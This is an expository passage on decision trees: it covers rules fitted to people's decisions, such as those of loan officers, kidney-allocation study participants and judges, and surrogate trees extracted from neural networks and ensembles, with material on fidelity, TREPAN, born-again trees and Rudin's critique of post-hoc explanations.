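| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

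The trees did worst, but this might be because the models did not all receive the same inputs, rather than because people do not choose in a tree-like way. Cousins and colleagues gave the logistic model the differences between the two patients, but they describe the tree as using all the features. If those were each patient's separate values, the tree had a harder task.

Suppose each patient's expected extra life is one, two or three decades. A tree that tests one patient's value at a time needs at least seven leaves to determine which patient would gain more. If the data include the difference between the two patients' values, three leaves are enough. Models that add up features are less affected, because they can subtract one patient's value from the other's with a negative weight. Part of the trees' disadvantage may therefore come from the form of the data. A fairer comparison would also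 give the trees the differences.

The simulated people are useful because we know how they decide. One of them gives a point to the patient with more expected years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. The simulation adds random noise to the difference in points, then chooses the patient who is ahead. The noise is large enough that a patient who is one point behind still gets the kidney about 16% of the time, so no model could predict every choice.

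The tree predicted 68% of this simulated person's choices, the logistic model 74% and the two-stage model 76%. The two-stage model also recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, which Cousins and colleagues say were hard to see in the tree.

Trees are poor at displaying a count even when they predict it perfectly. Suppose Ben used three warning signs (debts, a low income and a new job) and still refused at two points. The smallest tree for his decisions has six leaves, and three of its rules end in refusal:

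- if debts and low income, then refuse
- if debts, income not low and new job, then refuse
- if no debts, low income and new job, then refuse.

All three rules are correct, but a reader would have to compare them to realise that Ben is counting. The conditions "income not low" and "no debts" are also redundant.

For one real participant, the tree still showed two patterns that the logistic model could not. Extra years of life mattered mainly when a patient had no dependents, and having any dependents mattered more than how many there were. The tree showed these patterns even though it predicted 70% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the logistic model. The two-stage model also showed both patterns and predicted 78%.

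The two-stage model's success has the same limits as that of the other models. In the first study, it was no more accurate than the logistic model. Some of the simulated people also made their choices without adding anything up. One compared the patients' expected years of life, after rounding, and considered dependents only to break a tie, then waiting time only if the patients were still tied. Although the two-stage model works by addition, it predicted this simulated person's choices better than a logistic model or a neural network did.

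This is possible because a weighted sum can produce the same choices as a sequence of comparisons. Suppose three features each differ by at most two units between patients, and we give them weights of 9, 3 and 1. The second and third features together can then contribute at most 8, which is too little to outweigh a difference of one unit in the first. The sum and the sequence always lead to the same choice of patient, so we could not tell which method the person uses even if both predicted every choice correctly.

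### Asking people how they decide

The simulated procedures came from interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 20 members of the American public which features should matter when allocating kidneys, then showed each person three pairs of patients and discussed the reasons for each choice.

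Half of the participants described thresholds or other uneven ways of using a feature. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and some counted waiting time only after about five years. Participants also described ignoring small differences, giving points to patients and ranking features by importance. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview. A model fitted to all of a person's choices would combine those made before and after such a change, and might describe neither opinion accurately.

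These accounts contain information that a table of choices lacks. If someone says she ignores the number of dependents beyond the first, we know what to look for in her later choices. But people can be wrong about how they decide, and an interviewer's question may lead them to make up a reason. Three choices per person are also too few to check most of what the participants said.

Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had influenced them, and compared the points with the weights in a model of their judgments. A weighted sum of nine pieces of information correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings of people's intelligence, while his own second set of ratings, made several days later, correlated only 0.88 with the first. Yet his points differed considerably from the model's weights for three of the nine pieces of information. Another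 judge's ratings were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.83, but his points agreed closely with the weights.

Dhami found a similar mismatch in court. The best predictor of some magistrates' decisions was information that bail law does not mention, but the magistrates did not describe it as influential. They may not have known that it affected them, or not wanted to say so. The model could also be wrong, if the information was only correlated with what they actually used. The two traffic judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

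### When one tree describes many people

So far, each set of rules has come from one person's decisions, but a bank is more likely to have a table that combines the decisions of many officers. A tree fitted to such a table can accurately describe the officers' decisions as a group without describing those of any one officer.

Suppose Dan refuses everyone with debts, Eve refuses everyone with a low income, and Finn refuses everyone in a new job. All three decide the same 200 applications, 25 for each of the eight possible combinations of these warning signs. The combined table has 600 decisions.

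| Warning signs | Decisions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0% |
| One | 225 | 33% |
| Two | 225 | 67% |
| Three | 75 | 100% |

A tree fitted to all 600 decisions refuses applicants with at least two warning signs. It appears to describe an officer who counts points, as Ben does, although each of the three officers considers only one feature. The tree agrees with each of them on 75% of the applications. A separate tree fitted to each officer's decisions would have one test and make no errors.

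The pooled tree can still be used to predict how often applicants will be refused. If the bank assigns applicants to these officers at random, someone with two warning signs has a two-in-three chance of refusal. But if she is refused, it would be wrong to tell her that "the officer" weighed her two problems together. Her officer refused her because of only one of them, and which one depends on who had her file.

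Adding each officer's name to the table helps, but a greedy program would use the names only further down the tree. Each of the three officers refuses half of their applicants, so splitting on the name first would not lower the impurity at all. The program would start with one of the warning signs, such as debts, and a reader could then get the impression that Eve and Finn also begin with debts.

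People do differ in this way. Each warning sign's confidence for one of the two traffic judges was almost uncorrelated with its confidence for the other (a correlation of 0.07). One judge also treated some combinations of ethnicity with age or attendance in court differently, while the researchers found no such pattern for his colleague. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, 14 of 20 people chose the same patient in one comparison and 12 of 20 in another. A rule that gave the majority's choice would have been wrong about six people in the first comparison and eight in the second.

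Pooling can still be the better choice if the aim is to predict an outcome. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for a typical clinician, because individual errors partly cancelled out. A model of this average was no more accurate than the average itself, since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But such a model does not describe any clinician's reasoning, because the average rating was not the judgment of any one clinician.

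### Trees as hypotheses about process

Some psychologists propose trees as accounts of how people decide. A fast-and-frugal tree allows a decision after every test, so a person can often stop before looking at all the information. Ada's procedure is an example, since she approves without looking at the income if there are no debts.

Proposing such a tree as the process by which she decides means claiming that she looks for information in a certain order, stops when she reaches an answer and ignores the rest. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the tree predicted every choice correctly, so researchers can test them separately. Suppose the three officers use an electronic file that shows debts and income on different pages and records which pages each officer opens.

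| Observation | Ada | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt pages opened | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Income pages opened | 90 | 200 | 0 |
| Slowest decisions | Applicants with debts | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Likely explanation of a refusal | "She had debts, so I checked her income" | "She had two points" | "The clerk had flagged her" |

The officers' choices are identical, but we could easily tell the officers apart using these records. Response times are weaker evidence than the record of pages, because Ben might be slow for other reasons, such as a badly written file. The explanations are useful mainly as a check. If Carol claimed to weigh debts against income but had never opened either page, we would have good reason to doubt her.

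Laboratory studies have used similar methods. In a simulated stock market, Newell and colleagues found in 2004 that people's search for information depended on both how reliable each clue was and how often it distinguished between two companies. In 2007, Nosofsky and Bergert concluded from response times that people with extensive practice at a task had learned to treat related features as one combined clue and checked these combined clues in order. An experienced officer might come to see "debts with a low income" as a single pattern. A tree fitted to her decisions would be the same, even though she no longer checked debts and income separately.

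Including response times in a model does not by itself test the model's account of how people decide. Of the models that Cousins and colleagues compared, only the drift-diffusion model used response times. It treats a choice as the gradual build-up of evidence for one option, and it predicted 89% and 88% of choices in the two kidney studies, about the same as the logistic model. But the comparison scored the models only on which patient people chose. To use response times as evidence about the process, we would also have to check whether the model predicted them.

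Search records have limits too. Ben might stop once he realises that an applicant without debts can never reach two points. He would then open the same pages as Ada, even though he still counts points. The layout of the file can also change how an officer decides. A 2008 review by Bröder and Newell suggests that finding information takes people more effort than combining it. An officer might therefore count points when everything is on one page but stop early when each fact takes another click.

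The most informative cases are those where the proposed processes lead to different decisions. Ada and Ben make the same decision on every applicant described only by debts and income, but they differ on the applicant with debts, missed payments and a good income. To identify Carol, the researchers could ask the clerk to flag a few invented applications at random. If Carol refuses the flagged applicants whatever their debts and income, she is following the flag.

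## Rules fitted to the outputs of a trained model

A surrogate tree is a decision tree fitted to a trained model's outputs instead of to true outcomes. To build one, analysts can have the model process a million invented loan applications, far more than a loan officer could decide before getting tired or careless.

### Building a surrogate tree

Suppose the bank replaces its officer with a neural network that reads a dozen facts about each applicant and returns "refuse" or "approve". An analyst who wants rules for the network takes five steps:

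1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 1,000 past applications or 1,000 invented ones.
2. Run the network on each input.
3. Record its outputs as the labels, ignoring what happened to any real loans.
4. Fit a tree to this table with an ordinary tree-learning program.
5. Run the tree and the network on fresh inputs and count how often they agree.

The last step gives the tree's fidelity:

fidelity = (fresh inputs on which tree and model agree) / (all fresh inputs)

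The analyst normally limits the tree's size because nobody could read an exact copy with thousands of leaves. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) follows these steps with CART and allows at most 32 rules of up to five conditions each.

In our example, the surrogate has the same three leaves as the original loan tree. On 1,000 fresh inputs, it gives these results:

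| Rule | Inputs covered | Network agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| If debts and low income, then refuse | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| If debts and income not low, then approve | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| If no debts, then approve | 550 | 500 | 91% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Fidelity measures agreement with the network, so a tree can have high fidelity to a network that is usually wrong. Like confidence, fidelity should be compared with a base rate. For example, one task Ramon and colleagues use is to identify news posts about atheism, which make up 4% of the collection. If a model flagged 4% of the posts, a tree that flagged none would agree with the model on 96% of them but would not explain why the model flagged the rest.

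For such cases, Ramon and colleagues suggest an F-score, which combines two shares into one number:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the tree's positive outputs that match the model's, and recall is the share of the model's positive outputs that the tree reproduces. The loan surrogate refuses 250 applicants, and the network refuses all of them plus another 50. The tree therefore has a precision of 100%, a recall of 83% and an F-score of 0.91 for refusals. The tree that flags no posts about atheism has a recall and an F-score of zero.

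### What confidence and coverage now mean

The officer approved 91 of 110 applicants without debts, and some of the 19 refusals could have been lapses. By contrast, a deterministic network always produces identical outputs for identical inputs, so the 50 applicants without debts whom it refused must differ from the 500 it approved in at least one input. The rule's 91% confidence therefore measures how well the rule fits the network, not how uncertain the network was.

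State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) make this change of meaning explicit in *REASONX*. Their program answers questions about a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for another model. If the tree is the model, the confidence at a leaf estimates how often the leaf's prediction matches the true label. If the tree is a surrogate, the same number is the fidelity at that leaf, the estimated probability that the other model gives the same output.

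The user can set a minimum confidence for the leaves the program considers. In our example, with a threshold of 95%, the program would return no rule for an applicant without debts, because their leaf has a confidence of only 91%. This is better than returning a rule that looks as reliable as the other two, but it leaves 55% of applicants without an explanation.

No tree could make fewer than 40 errors on the officer's decisions, but a tree fitted to the outputs of a deterministic network can make none, provided it can use every feature that the network uses. The analyst can keep splitting any mixed leaf until the tree matches every output in the table.

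Sometimes the analyst deliberately gives the tree different features from those the model uses. Ramon and colleagues cite a model that predicts personality from the Facebook pages people like. Users liked an average of 170 of 55,814 pages, so the average page was liked by only 0.3% of users, and a rule about one page covers very few users. Ramon and colleagues propose grouping related pages into broader features, such as an interest in machine learning, and find that rules built on these groups imitate the models better. But two users can have the same interests and like different pages, so a leaf may still contain users whom the model classifies differently, however far the tree grows.

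Sampling error remains, but the analyst can easily reduce it by running the model on more inputs. The 95% interval for 500 agreements out of 550 runs from 88% to 93%. If another 50,000 inputs in that leaf showed a similar rate of agreement, the interval would be only about half a percentage point wide. Collecting that many decisions from the officer would take decades.

Coverage also changes meaning. For the officer's records, it was the share of real applicants who met a rule's conditions. State and colleagues define it as the estimated probability that an input meets all the conditions on a path. This probability depends on where the inputs come from. In the officer's records, 45% of applicants had debts, 40% had low incomes and 25% had both. If the analyst invents applications by drawing debts and income independently at those rates, only 18% will have both, so the refusal rule's coverage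 falls from 25% to 18% even though the network and the rule are the same.

### TREPAN

The best-known early program of this kind is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 to extract trees from neural networks. In an ordinary tree program, each split divides the cases again, so deeper splits are based on less data. TREPAN avoided this by generating new inputs that met the conditions on a path and using the network to label them.

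TREPAN also allowed m-of-n tests, which check whether at least m of n conditions hold. When Ben counted three warning signs, an ordinary tree needed six leaves to reproduce his decisions. TREPAN could use the single test "at least 2 of debts, low income and new job", which needs only two leaves. The tree is much smaller, but the reader has to count the conditions that hold.

TREPAN chose which leaf to split next by estimating where the tree had most fidelity to gain:

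priority = (share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

A leaf that receives 55% of inputs and agrees with the network on 91% of them has a priority of about 0.05. A leaf that receives 2% of inputs and agrees on half of them has a priority of 0.01. TREPAN would split the large leaf first. If the tree reached its size limit before TREPAN split the small leaf, that leaf's rule would still disagree with the network on half of its inputs.

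### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extended the idea of generating inputs. Their program first estimates how the features vary together in the training data by fitting a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The features are independent within each Gaussian, but the mixture can still represent links between them. For example, one Gaussian might describe young patients with few illnesses, and another older patients with many.

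The program then grows the tree one split at a time. For each leaf, it draws a fixed number of new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path, labels them with the model and finds the best split. It scores the split by

gain = H(leaf) − H(left side) − H(right side),

where H is the Gini impurity of a group multiplied by the probability that an input falls in it. The program splits the leaf with the highest gain and repeats until the tree reaches the chosen size or no split helps.

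Bastani and colleagues draw inputs for a leaf directly from the region it covers. The simplest alternative, drawing from the whole distribution and discarding inputs that do not fit, takes about 100,000 draws to obtain 1,000 inputs for a leaf that receives 1% of them. Their program calculates how much of each Gaussian lies within the leaf's limits, picks a Gaussian in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the permitted range. If two equally common Gaussians have 20% and 5% of their probability inside the leaf, the program picks the first one 80% of the time.

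Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough inputs, the tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. This protects against overfitting but does not guarantee high fidelity, because even with unlimited data a tree of 15 tests cannot match a model that takes 500 tests to reproduce.

They compared their program with CART, which could use only the model's outputs on the existing training cases. The table shows the classification results as F-scores on held-out cases.

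| Data | Model | Model's accuracy (F) | Fidelity, new program (F) | Fidelity, CART (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
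| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new program did better every time, but often by very little. Its largest advantage was on the prostate data, which cover only 97 patients. We expect generated inputs to help most when there are so few patients, but the small sample also makes the comparison less certain.

More inputs also made the trees more stable. When the program extracted ten trees from the same forest using 2,000 inputs per leaf, an average of 52% of the tests in corresponding positions were identical. With 20,000 inputs, the average rose to 67%, so about a third of the tests still depended on which inputs the program happened to draw. An older method that discards unsuitable inputs reached only 22% and 25%.

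Both programs are now mainly of historical interest. Ramon and colleagues returned to plain CART and left a comparison with query-based methods to later research. State and colleagues accept a tree from any source and assume that its fidelity is high enough. Vidal and Ferry point out that the exact search methods for small trees could also build surrogates, using the model's outputs as labels. Other recent work either requires perfect agreement with the model or imitates it only near one input.

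### The nail infection that seemed to protect against diabetes

The main test of the 2017 program used the records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider. A random forest predicted which patients were at high risk of diabetes from 384 features, including diagnoses, prescriptions and age. Its predictions were not very good, with an F-score of 0.24.

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the forest, using either a tree with 31 nodes or a shorter rule list, both surrogates for that forest. The students answered more accurately with the tree. The difference was clearest on a question about which parts of the model mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered it correctly, compared with 65% with the list. Many students seem to have had trouble keeping track of the conditions a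 list leaves unstated.

The researchers also checked whether answers read correctly from the surrogates were true of the forest. On the four questions they could check, all of the tree's answers matched the forest's behaviour, but one of the rule list's did not, so a student who read the list correctly could still learn something false about the forest.

One strange branch of the tree classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection or abdominal pain. A physician told the researchers that these conditions had no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have advised them on how to lower their risk.

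The records supported the physician's suggestion. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visits had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one, although we would expect the second group to be sicker. This doesn't prove the suggestion, because people who visit doctors may differ in other ways. As in the asthma example, a hospital that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from patients whose risk that care had lowered.

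An ordinary list of important features would not have revealed the problem, because none of the features in this branch was among the forest's 40 most important. Abdominal pain had a very slight positive correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). The researchers confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data. Without that check, the strange branch could have been an error in the tree.

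### When a high average hides a group

In a later version of the work, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim describe a case study with three physicians. They also make the stronger claim that any significant bias in the model should appear in the tree if the tree is a good approximation. A bank or hospital whose experts approve the tree could then use the more accurate model with some confidence that it is free of serious bias.

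This argument depends on where the disagreements fall. The loan surrogate agrees with the network on 95% of 1,000 inputs, which leaves 50 disagreements. If the inputs include exactly 50 self-employed applicants without debts, and the network refuses all of them, the rule "if no debts, then approve" is wrong for this whole group and right for everyone else. An expert reading the three rules would find nothing wrong with them, and the bank would then refuse every self-employed applicant without debts.

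Checking each leaf separately helps a little. It shows that the problem lies among applicants without debts, where fidelity is 91%, but not that it affects only the self-employed. If overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share s of the inputs, the fidelity within that group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/s,

or zero if this is negative. With 95% overall fidelity, the worst case is 90% for a group that makes up half of the inputs, 80% for a quarter, 50% for a tenth and zero for a twentieth. The smaller the group, the less the average guarantees.

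One more leaf, created by a split on self-employment, would make the tree agree with the network completely. The tree might lack that leaf because the analyst left out the feature, set a minimum leaf size above 50 or stopped growing the tree at three leaves. A priority rule like TREPAN's makes the last cause more likely for small groups.

The overall figure also depends on how many self-employed applicants the analyst includes. The same tree has a fidelity of 99% if those without debts make up 1% of the inputs, but 80% if they make up 20%. A fidelity figure such as 95% is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs.

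A suspected gap is easy to test. The analyst can invent 200 self-employed applicants without debts, run them through the network and see that the rule fails. It is harder to know which groups to test. With a dozen yes-or-no features, there are 220 groups defined by the presence of three of them, and none is an obvious place to start.

### Converting an ensemble into one exact tree

Exact conversion avoids the problem by allowing no disagreements between the tree and the original model. According to Vidal and Ferry, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a program can turn any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Vidal and Schiffer called the results born-again trees, a name that Breiman and Shang had used in 1996 for approximate surrogates.

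This is possible because every tree in an ensemble compares features with fixed cut-offs. The cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant within each box. The program works on larger and larger blocks of these boxes. If the output is the same throughout a block, the block needs only one leaf. Otherwise, the program tries every cut through the block, adds the sizes of the best trees for the two parts, and keeps the smallest total. It saves time in the same ways as the exact search programs for single trees.

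The number of blocks grows quickly. An ensemble with ten cut-offs on each of five features creates 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes, which form about 1.25 billion blocks. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble.

The smallest tree that exactly reproduces a model's outputs may also be far too large to read. For example, a simple ensemble takes a majority vote among trees that each test a different yes-or-no feature. A single tree that reproduces this vote has to keep testing features until one side has a majority, so it becomes very large when there are many features.

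| One-test trees in the vote | Leaves in the ensemble | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |

Reordering the tests would not help, because what remains after each test depends only on the number of votes so far. TREPAN could express the last of these ensembles as one test, "at least 11 of 21". When the trees in an ensemble share features, the equivalent single tree can be much smaller. For a forest of 500 trees that use only debts and low income, each recorded as yes or no, it never needs more than four leaves.

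If the exact tree is small enough to read, its rules have 100% fidelity for every group and every choice of inputs. Their coverage still depends on which inputs we count.

Several methods reduce the computation needed for exactness by relaxing the requirements. A born-again tree can be built to match the ensemble only in part of the input space, or only in regions that contain data. Emine and colleagues proposed in 2025 to keep an ensemble but remove as many of its trees as possible without changing any output. Their program chooses a smaller, reweighted set of trees, searches for an input on which its output differs from the original ensemble's, and adds that input as a constraint. It repeats this until it finds no such input.

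Two methods from 2026 build on this one. Yajima and Matsui guarantee agreement only for plausible inputs, meaning those in a region that contains a chosen share of the data. Akkerman and colleagues also leave out inputs on which the original ensemble is not confident. Both methods can remove more trees, but the guarantee no longer covers unusual cases or, in the second method, borderline ones. If the chosen share is 95%, the self-employed applicants could all be in the other 5%.

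### Trees and more complex networks

Exact conversion works for ensembles of trees because their boundaries run parallel to the feature axes. A neural network can have slanted or curved boundaries, which a tree can only approximate in steps. For example, a network might refuse anyone whose debts exceed their annual income. A tree could approximate this by dividing income into equal bands and choosing one cut-off for debts in each. If both amounts are spread evenly between zero and £50,000, a tree with ten leaves would agree with the network on 95% of inputs, and one with a hundred leaves on 99.5%. Each tenfold reduction in disagreement takes ten times as many rules. The remaining disagreements all involve applicants whose debts are close to their income, so the rules are least reliable for borderline cases.

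We expect the problem to get worse as networks become more complex. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tested this with local surrogates. As in LIME, they generated inputs close to one case and gave the closest ones the most weight. They used a linear formula, an ordinary decision tree and a "neural" decision tree with gradual splits as surrogates for networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers.

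They report that the ordinary tree's fidelity levelled off or fell once a network had two or three hidden layers. The linear formula's fidelity was lower, often below 0.2, while the neural tree's stayed much higher. In a separate comparison on eight datasets, all using a network with four hidden layers, the ordinary tree's fidelity ranged from 0.40 on wine data to 0.89 on California house prices. The neural tree scored higher on all eight.

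Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's figures measure fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, not by the percentage of decisions on which the two models agree. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. If a network gives four similar applicants refusal probabilities of 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, a tree that gives all four 93% has an R² of zero, yet both models refuse all four. Rules with a low R² can therefore still predict every decision near a case correctly.

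The evidence on depth is also mixed. With four hidden layers, the linear formula scored above 0.2 on all eight datasets, and it beat the ordinary tree on the diabetes data (0.89 against 0.56) and on house prices in Ames, Iowa (0.87 against 0.51). A network with many layers can still be nearly linear around a particular input. The number of layers seems to matter less than the shape of the network's output near the input being explained.

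A larger tree may recover some of the lost fidelity, as Di Castro and Bertini found with their credit-risk network. The neural tree achieves its higher fidelity by replacing each yes-or-no test with a gradual one. An applicant just below the income cut-off then goes partly down both branches, and the output combines several leaves. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos think such a tree is still readable, because a user can follow the main path. But if applicants belong partly to several leaves, we can no longer find a rule's coverage by counting the applicants who meet its conditions, or its confidence by counting how many of them it classifies correctly.

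## What extracted rules leave out about a model's internal workings

When a surrogate tree agrees with a network on 95% of inputs, people often say that its rules explain the network. They could mean any of three things:

- the rules predict the network's outputs
- the rules capture what makes the network accurate
- the rules describe how the network computes its outputs.

Fidelity measures only how well the rules predict outputs. The other two claims need evidence of their own.

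### Two networks with the same rules

Suppose a bank has two small neural networks, A and B. Each takes two inputs, one for debts and one for a low income. An input is 1 if the applicant has that problem and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output, each network computes one or more numbers called hidden units.

Network A has one hidden unit, which is 1 only for applicants with both problems, and it refuses whenever this unit is 1. Network B has two hidden units, one that copies the debts input and one that copies the income input, and it refuses if their sum is above 1.5.

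| Applicant | A's hidden unit | B's hidden units | B's total | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, low income | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | Refuse |
| Debts, income not low | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Approve |
| No debts, low income | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | Approve |
| No debts, income not low | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Approve |

A surrogate tree fitted to either network gives the rule "if debts and low income, then refuse" with 100% fidelity. An analyst could test all four possible inputs and still be unable to tell the networks apart. Loan officers who reach the same decisions in different ways pose the same problem, except that we can inspect a network's internal workings.

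Because of this difference, internal faults affect A and B differently, in ways the surrogate's rule does not predict. If a fault fixes A's hidden unit at 1, A refuses everyone. If a fault fixes B's debts unit at 1, B refuses everyone with a low income and approves everyone else.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic pair. One network feeds its units' values back into itself, while the other passes them along a chain with no feedback. At the moment the researchers read the output, both networks give each answer with exactly the same probability, so trials that only set the input and read this output can't tell them apart, however many are run. Recording a single unit inside the network, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials on average.

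### Copying outputs without copying accuracy

A surrogate could also match most of a network's outputs but lose whatever made the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this on medical insurance data by comparing a neural network with two linear formulas, one fitted to the actual costs and the other to the network's outputs. The second formula, the surrogate, reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs (R² = 0.92).

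| Model | Fitted to | R² for actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | The network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitated the network well but predicted costs less accurately than a plain linear formula. The 8% of variation it missed seems to include much of what made the network more accurate than the baseline.

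The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 between the two linear formulas must come from this network's own errors, or from fitting and testing the formulas on limited data. If the network's outputs were the true average costs for each kind of customer, then with enough data the best linear surrogate for the network would also be the best linear formula for the costs. Eshbaugh gives no error ranges for these figures, so we can't tell how much of the drop would appear in another sample.

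A second experiment, on California house prices, tested the models on homes unlike those in the training data. Eshbaugh trained them on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them separately on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Income range | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
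| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate was clearly worse than the network for middle incomes and better for high incomes. The network's predictions became much less accurate for expensive areas it had not seen in training. Fidelity could not show this drop because it compares the surrogate only with the network.

All of Eshbaugh's surrogates are linear, so the experiments do not show how often trees have this problem, but simple arithmetic shows that they can. Suppose a network correctly predicts whether 900 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and a tree trained on the real outcomes is right about 870. A surrogate tree agrees with the network on 950 borrowers, a fidelity of 95%. In each of the other 50 cases, one of the two must be right and the other wrong. The surrogate is therefore right about 950 borrowers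 if it is right in all 50 cases, but only 850 if the network is, which is fewer than the tree trained on the real outcomes.

A bank that wants to know what predicts default should therefore fit its rules to actual loan outcomes, and use rules fitted to the network's outputs only to study the network.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates should not count as explanations. She reasons that a surrogate that copied a model perfectly could replace it, so any surrogate we still need alongside the model must be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A user who does not know which tenth cannot trust the explanations, and so has no good reason to trust the model.

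A user can often find out which cases the tree gets wrong. A bank can run each applicant through both the network and the tree, and give no rule when they disagree. The loan surrogate disagreed with its network on about 50 of 1,000 inputs, so the bank would give 950 applicants a rule that at least leads to the network's decision, and tell the other 50 that no simple rule fits their case. This does not help an outsider who has some of the model's past outputs but cannot run it on new cases.

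A rule can give the wrong reason even when the outputs agree. That network refused self-employed applicants even if they had no debts. The tree and the network would both refuse a self-employed applicant with debts and a low income. The tree's rule would attribute the refusal to her debts and income, but the network would still refuse her if she paid off her debts.

Another reply is that the acceptable error depends on the use. An auditor choosing which files to read could use rules that are right 90% of the time, but a refused applicant is asking about one decision. Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models, where the cases a surrogate gets wrong may be the ones that matter.

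Converting a random forest exactly into a single tree is a partial exception to her claim that surrogates must be wrong. But if the tree is small enough to read, the conversion supports her practical advice, because the bank could use the tree instead of the forest. The exact tree would still help a regulator who wants to understand the forest but cannot make the bank replace it.

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate may use different features from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate with a rule about race could predict the outputs of a model like COMPAS fairly well even if that model never used race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS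 depended on race. Rudin argues that this was a mistake, because a formula of this kind cannot show whether COMPAS uses race. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

Researchers have shown that rules with high fidelity can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Vidal and Ferry warn more generally that explanations produced after training can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

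A surrogate's outputs may all be right even if it reaches them differently from the original model, so checking them more carefully does not solve this problem. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she prefers models that people can read directly. She reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

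### Rules built on hidden units

If rules about the inputs cannot describe a network's computation, an obvious next step is to write rules about its hidden units. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, do this in four steps:

1. Pick a layer of the network and look for units that tend to be higher for one class than for the others.
2. Give each of these units a cut-off, so that it becomes a yes-or-no condition.
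3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from these conditions.
4. Find out what each condition means in terms of the inputs.

The score used to choose a unit's cut-off is the share of sad messages for which the unit is above it plus the share of other messages for which the unit is below it. For example, shares of 90% and 80% give a score of 1.7 out of a possible 2.

The table compares the fidelity of the resulting rules with that of an ordinary C5.0 tree fitted to the inputs.

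| Data | Tree on the inputs | Rules from hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial "one or the other, but not both" problem | 53.0% | 90.3% |
| Breast cancer, hormone receptor status | 89.3% | 92.7% |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Gamma rays in telescope images | 85.4% | 90.8% |

The largest gain is on the artificial problem. The greedy program finds no useful first split there, as with the officer who refused applicants with debts or a low income but not both, and it stops at a single rule. The network has already combined the two features in its hidden units, so a program that starts from those units can find rules more easily. On the other data, the gains are between 2.7 and 5.4 percentage points.

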